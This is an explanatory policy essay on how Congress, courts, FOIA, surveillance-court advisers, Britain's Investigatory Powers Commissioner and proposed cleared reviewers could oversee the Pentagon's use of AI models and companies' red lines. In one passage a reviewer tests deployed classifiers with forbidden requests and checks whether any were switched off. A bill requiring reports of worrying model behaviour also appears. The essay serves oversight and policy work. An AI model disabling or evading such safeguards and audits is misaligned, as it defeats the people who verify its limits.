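Congress sets rules for the military every year in the National Defense Authorization Act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. One requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, with classified details in an annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, its expected length and the weapon it covers. Staff could learn a lot from such a notice if a committee published it.

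Another provision requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Today's models will probably have been replaced long before then. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a model that helps 60 analysts choose targets on a restricted programme would not qualify.

The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to plan for much more capable AI. Basumallik and his colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Intelligence agencies have a separate duty to track the safety, fairness and effectiveness of their AI, according to Lawfare.

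The committees should soon hear about the autonomous weapons directive as well. On 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days, and an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the committees within 30 days of any change. That briefing matters especially to OpenAI's staff because their company's limit on autonomous weapons refers to Pentagon policy.

### Senator Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren first wrote to Hegseth on 23 March, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. She argued that allowing every lawful use would leave room for serious violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. On 6 July she sent him ten questions, several with many parts, and set a deadline of 20 July.

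Warren asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, whether any of them had been offered narrower language than Anthropic was, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets, how it checks the results, whether it analyses bulk data about Americans, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". An OpenAI or Google employee could have asked most of these questions.

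Hegseth is not known to have replied publicly. A senator in the minority party can write letters and question witnesses at hearings, but she can't issue a subpoena by herself. The Pentagon may have briefed committee members in private, so Warren might know more than she could reveal in her letter. Such a briefing would help Congress do its job, but it wouldn't give staff any more information.

One of her questions already had a partial answer in a court filing. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a sworn statement that the Pentagon's chief AI officer filed in June in a lawsuit against xAI. He stated that the government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" during the war with Iran. An xAI engineer could learn more about the military use of their work from that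 filing than from anything Congress had obtained in public. The statement does not specify what Grok did. Grok might have chosen targets or only formatted reports about them.

### The next defence bill

Congress could legislate on some of the issues Warren asked about. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require commanders to be able to supervise and stop any use of force by an autonomous or AI-enabled system. It would also ban certain kinds of domestic AI surveillance, with no waiver. The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate bill's surveillance wording is less specific than that of rival Democratic bills. The House version would require the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy within a year, which would give it much more discretion.

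Both versions would create a system for recording AI failures, and the Senate's would include near misses and unintended behaviour. But Just Security points out that few of the proposals behind these bills require anyone to record harm to civilians, or errors caused by operators trusting the model too much. If a model correctly summarises an outdated report and an officer bombs the wrong building as a result, the software hasn't failed. The Iranian school may have been such a case, as recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The Pentagon has not published a completed investigation.

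A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require AI contractors with deals worth at least $100 million to tell the Pentagon about a theft of model weights within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). This would help the Pentagon judge its suppliers, but because information would flow only to the Pentagon, it would not help employees assess what the Pentagon does.

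None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Congress could still drop any of the AI provisions from the final text.

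### Courts and state secrets

Courts have produced some of the best public evidence about military AI. Anthropic's lawsuit established that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the xAI case produced the statement about Grok. In both cases, the Pentagon chose to disclose unclassified facts because they helped its argument or because it had to answer a claim. It rarely has to disclose classified facts.

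Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must personally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim. The judge dismisses the case if it can't continue without the evidence.

The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from a bomber crash that killed three civilian engineers working on secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, relying on an official's description of the report, which no judge in the case had read. That description proved misleading when the report became public decades later. The report described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment.

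The privilege also protects companies. Five men sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, for allegedly planning the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. A former Jeppesen employee had sworn that a manager talked openly about such flights to new staff. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five, because it thought any trial would risk exposing secrets. The same court hears federal appeals from California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

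An AI company's employee would probably fail even earlier, because to sue in federal court she must show that the government's conduct has injured her personally. Unease about how a command uses her work isn't enough. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by lawyers and journalists who feared that the NSA was intercepting their calls, because they couldn't prove it was. The employee would likewise need to know how the government was using her work before she could ask a court to disclose it.

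### What freedom of information law reaches

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to companies, so an engineer can use it to request her employer's contract from the Pentagon but not from her employer. Agencies can withhold classified text and trade secrets, and they can sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists if confirming it would itself reveal protected information.

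When a company seeks an other transaction agreement for AI work, the law also shields its proposal, business plan and confidential technical information from disclosure for five years. If a 2025 proposal explained how the developer planned to reduce refusals, staff might have to wait until 2030 to read it.

The act still works better than its exemptions suggest, because a requester can sue and a judge can read the disputed pages in private. The Intercept sued and obtained contracts from which staff at four companies could learn things their managers had not told them. The act works well for obtaining contract terms but poorly for finding out about operations. For example, a log of prompts on a Secret network is a government record, but almost all of it would be exempt.

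### Outsiders in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that the government can let independent outsiders examine secret work. The court approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, and its judges normally hear only from the government. Since 2015, the law has required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for clearances. They may be experts in privacy, intelligence or communications technology. A judge normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but can decide that an appointment isn't appropriate.

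In 2015 an adviser argued that the FBI's searches of intercepted messages for information about Americans were unconstitutional, and the judge disagreed. In 2018 advisers challenged the FBI's search rules again. By then the FBI had run one batch of searches using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems. This time the judge found the rules inadequate. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI agreed to record its reasons before reading the results of certain searches about Americans. Redacted versions of the judge's ruling and the appeal decision became public in October 2019, a year after the judge ruled.

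The advisers could not stop anything, but they could make an argument that nobody else involved had a reason to make. In 2020 the court also asked David Kris, whom OpenAI later hired to help run its review of government work, to assess the FBI's plans for fixing errors in its applications. He told the court that the plans were inadequate.

A similar adviser on military AI would have a harder job. The surveillance court receives applications that set out what the government wants to do and why, but an analyst doesn't apply to anyone before typing a question into Maven. With no hearing to attend, the adviser would have to review samples afterwards. Even the court's advisers, though independent, see only what the judge and the government's secrecy rules allow.

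### Britain's commissioner

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner combines approval with inspection. For the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, a minister signs a warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. The judge considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, surveillance can start before this approval, but a judge must review it within three working days.

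The commissioner's inspectors later visit the agencies to check how they used their powers. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner on how new technology affects surveillance. The commissioner reports every year to the prime minister, who must lay the report before Parliament but can remove sensitive passages. The commissioner must tell anyone harmed by a serious error about it if telling them is in the public interest.

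The system's best-known failure was that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, kept intercepted data for longer than the law allowed and without proper controls. People inside MI5 had known about the problems for years before the service reported them to the commissioner in 2019. Judges had approved warrants without being told that MI5 was mishandling the data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The inspectors were independent and had the right to look, but they learned about the problem late because they depended on MI5 to point it out.

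The British system would still be better than the American one for an employee worried about surveillance, because someone outside the agency reviews the surveillance both before and after it happens. It would be less useful to an employee worried about weapons, because the commissioner does not approve air strikes. It also offers little to Google DeepMind's staff in London, because a British judge has no authority to inspect what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

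### Cleared technical reviewers

*When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) proposes independent technical bodies with clearances and the legal authority to verify that an AI contract's safeguards work on classified networks. This comes closer than anything else in public law to what staff are asking for, because the reviewers would check the company's limits as well as the government's rules. Ryan also wants developers to publish which provisions their government contracts include and which they have waived.

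Suppose a reviewer visits a command that uses an OpenAI model. She could enter 300 invented requests that the contract forbids, count how many the classifiers catch, and check whether anyone had switched a classifier off since her last visit. Neither step requires her to read a real prompt, so she could probably tell OpenAI's staff, with little risk, that the safeguards were running and caught, say, 270 of the 300 test requests. To find out whether analysts had broken the limits, she would have to read a sample of their work, which the Pentagon would resist much more strongly.

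Ryan leaves open who would appoint these reviewers and who could dismiss them. Given the firings of Storch and members of the privacy board, they would be safer working for GAO than for the President. They would also need to understand both large AI models and military operations, and most people with that knowledge already work for the companies or the Pentagon. Reviewers who hope to be hired by a company they review, such as OpenAI, would not be very independent of it.

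Every inspector is one more person who could leak a secret, and the government already accepts that risk for those who audit its nuclear weapons programmes. The Pentagon might still object to a reviewer on those grounds.

### Legality and promises

Suppose the inspector general investigates the analyst who used purchased phone records to list protesters in Chicago, and finds that a lawyer approved the search and no law forbade it. His job would be done, but OpenAI's engineers would still want to know whether the search broke the limit on domestic surveillance that their company had announced to them.

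Many people would say that elected officials, inspectors and judges should decide what the military may do, and that a company should decide what it is willing to sell. Altman said something similar in March when he told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, also wants Congress and the courts to settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but because she thinks contracts settle them badly. She argues that a company's remedy usually comes months or years too late.

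Public law should set the main limits, because a rule passed by Congress covers every supplier. If Congress banned AI profiling of Americans and a well-staffed inspector enforced the ban, many employees would have much less reason to ask about their own company's contract.

But the argument assumes that both halves of the work get done. The public bodies responsible for one half are currently short of staff, short of members or unable to publish what they find, and nobody outside the company has the job of checking the other half. OpenAI told its employees that it could verify its red lines. It still has to show that this is true, even if an inspector general never mentions the red lines, because checking them isn't an inspector general's job.

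Inspectors could narrow the gap without a new law where a limit is binding. They can already audit whether the Pentagon keeps to its contracts, so an inspector reviewing the Chicago search could also report whether the search complied with the supplier's terms. That would work for OpenAI's ban on deliberate tracking, but not for Google's reported terms, which are not binding.
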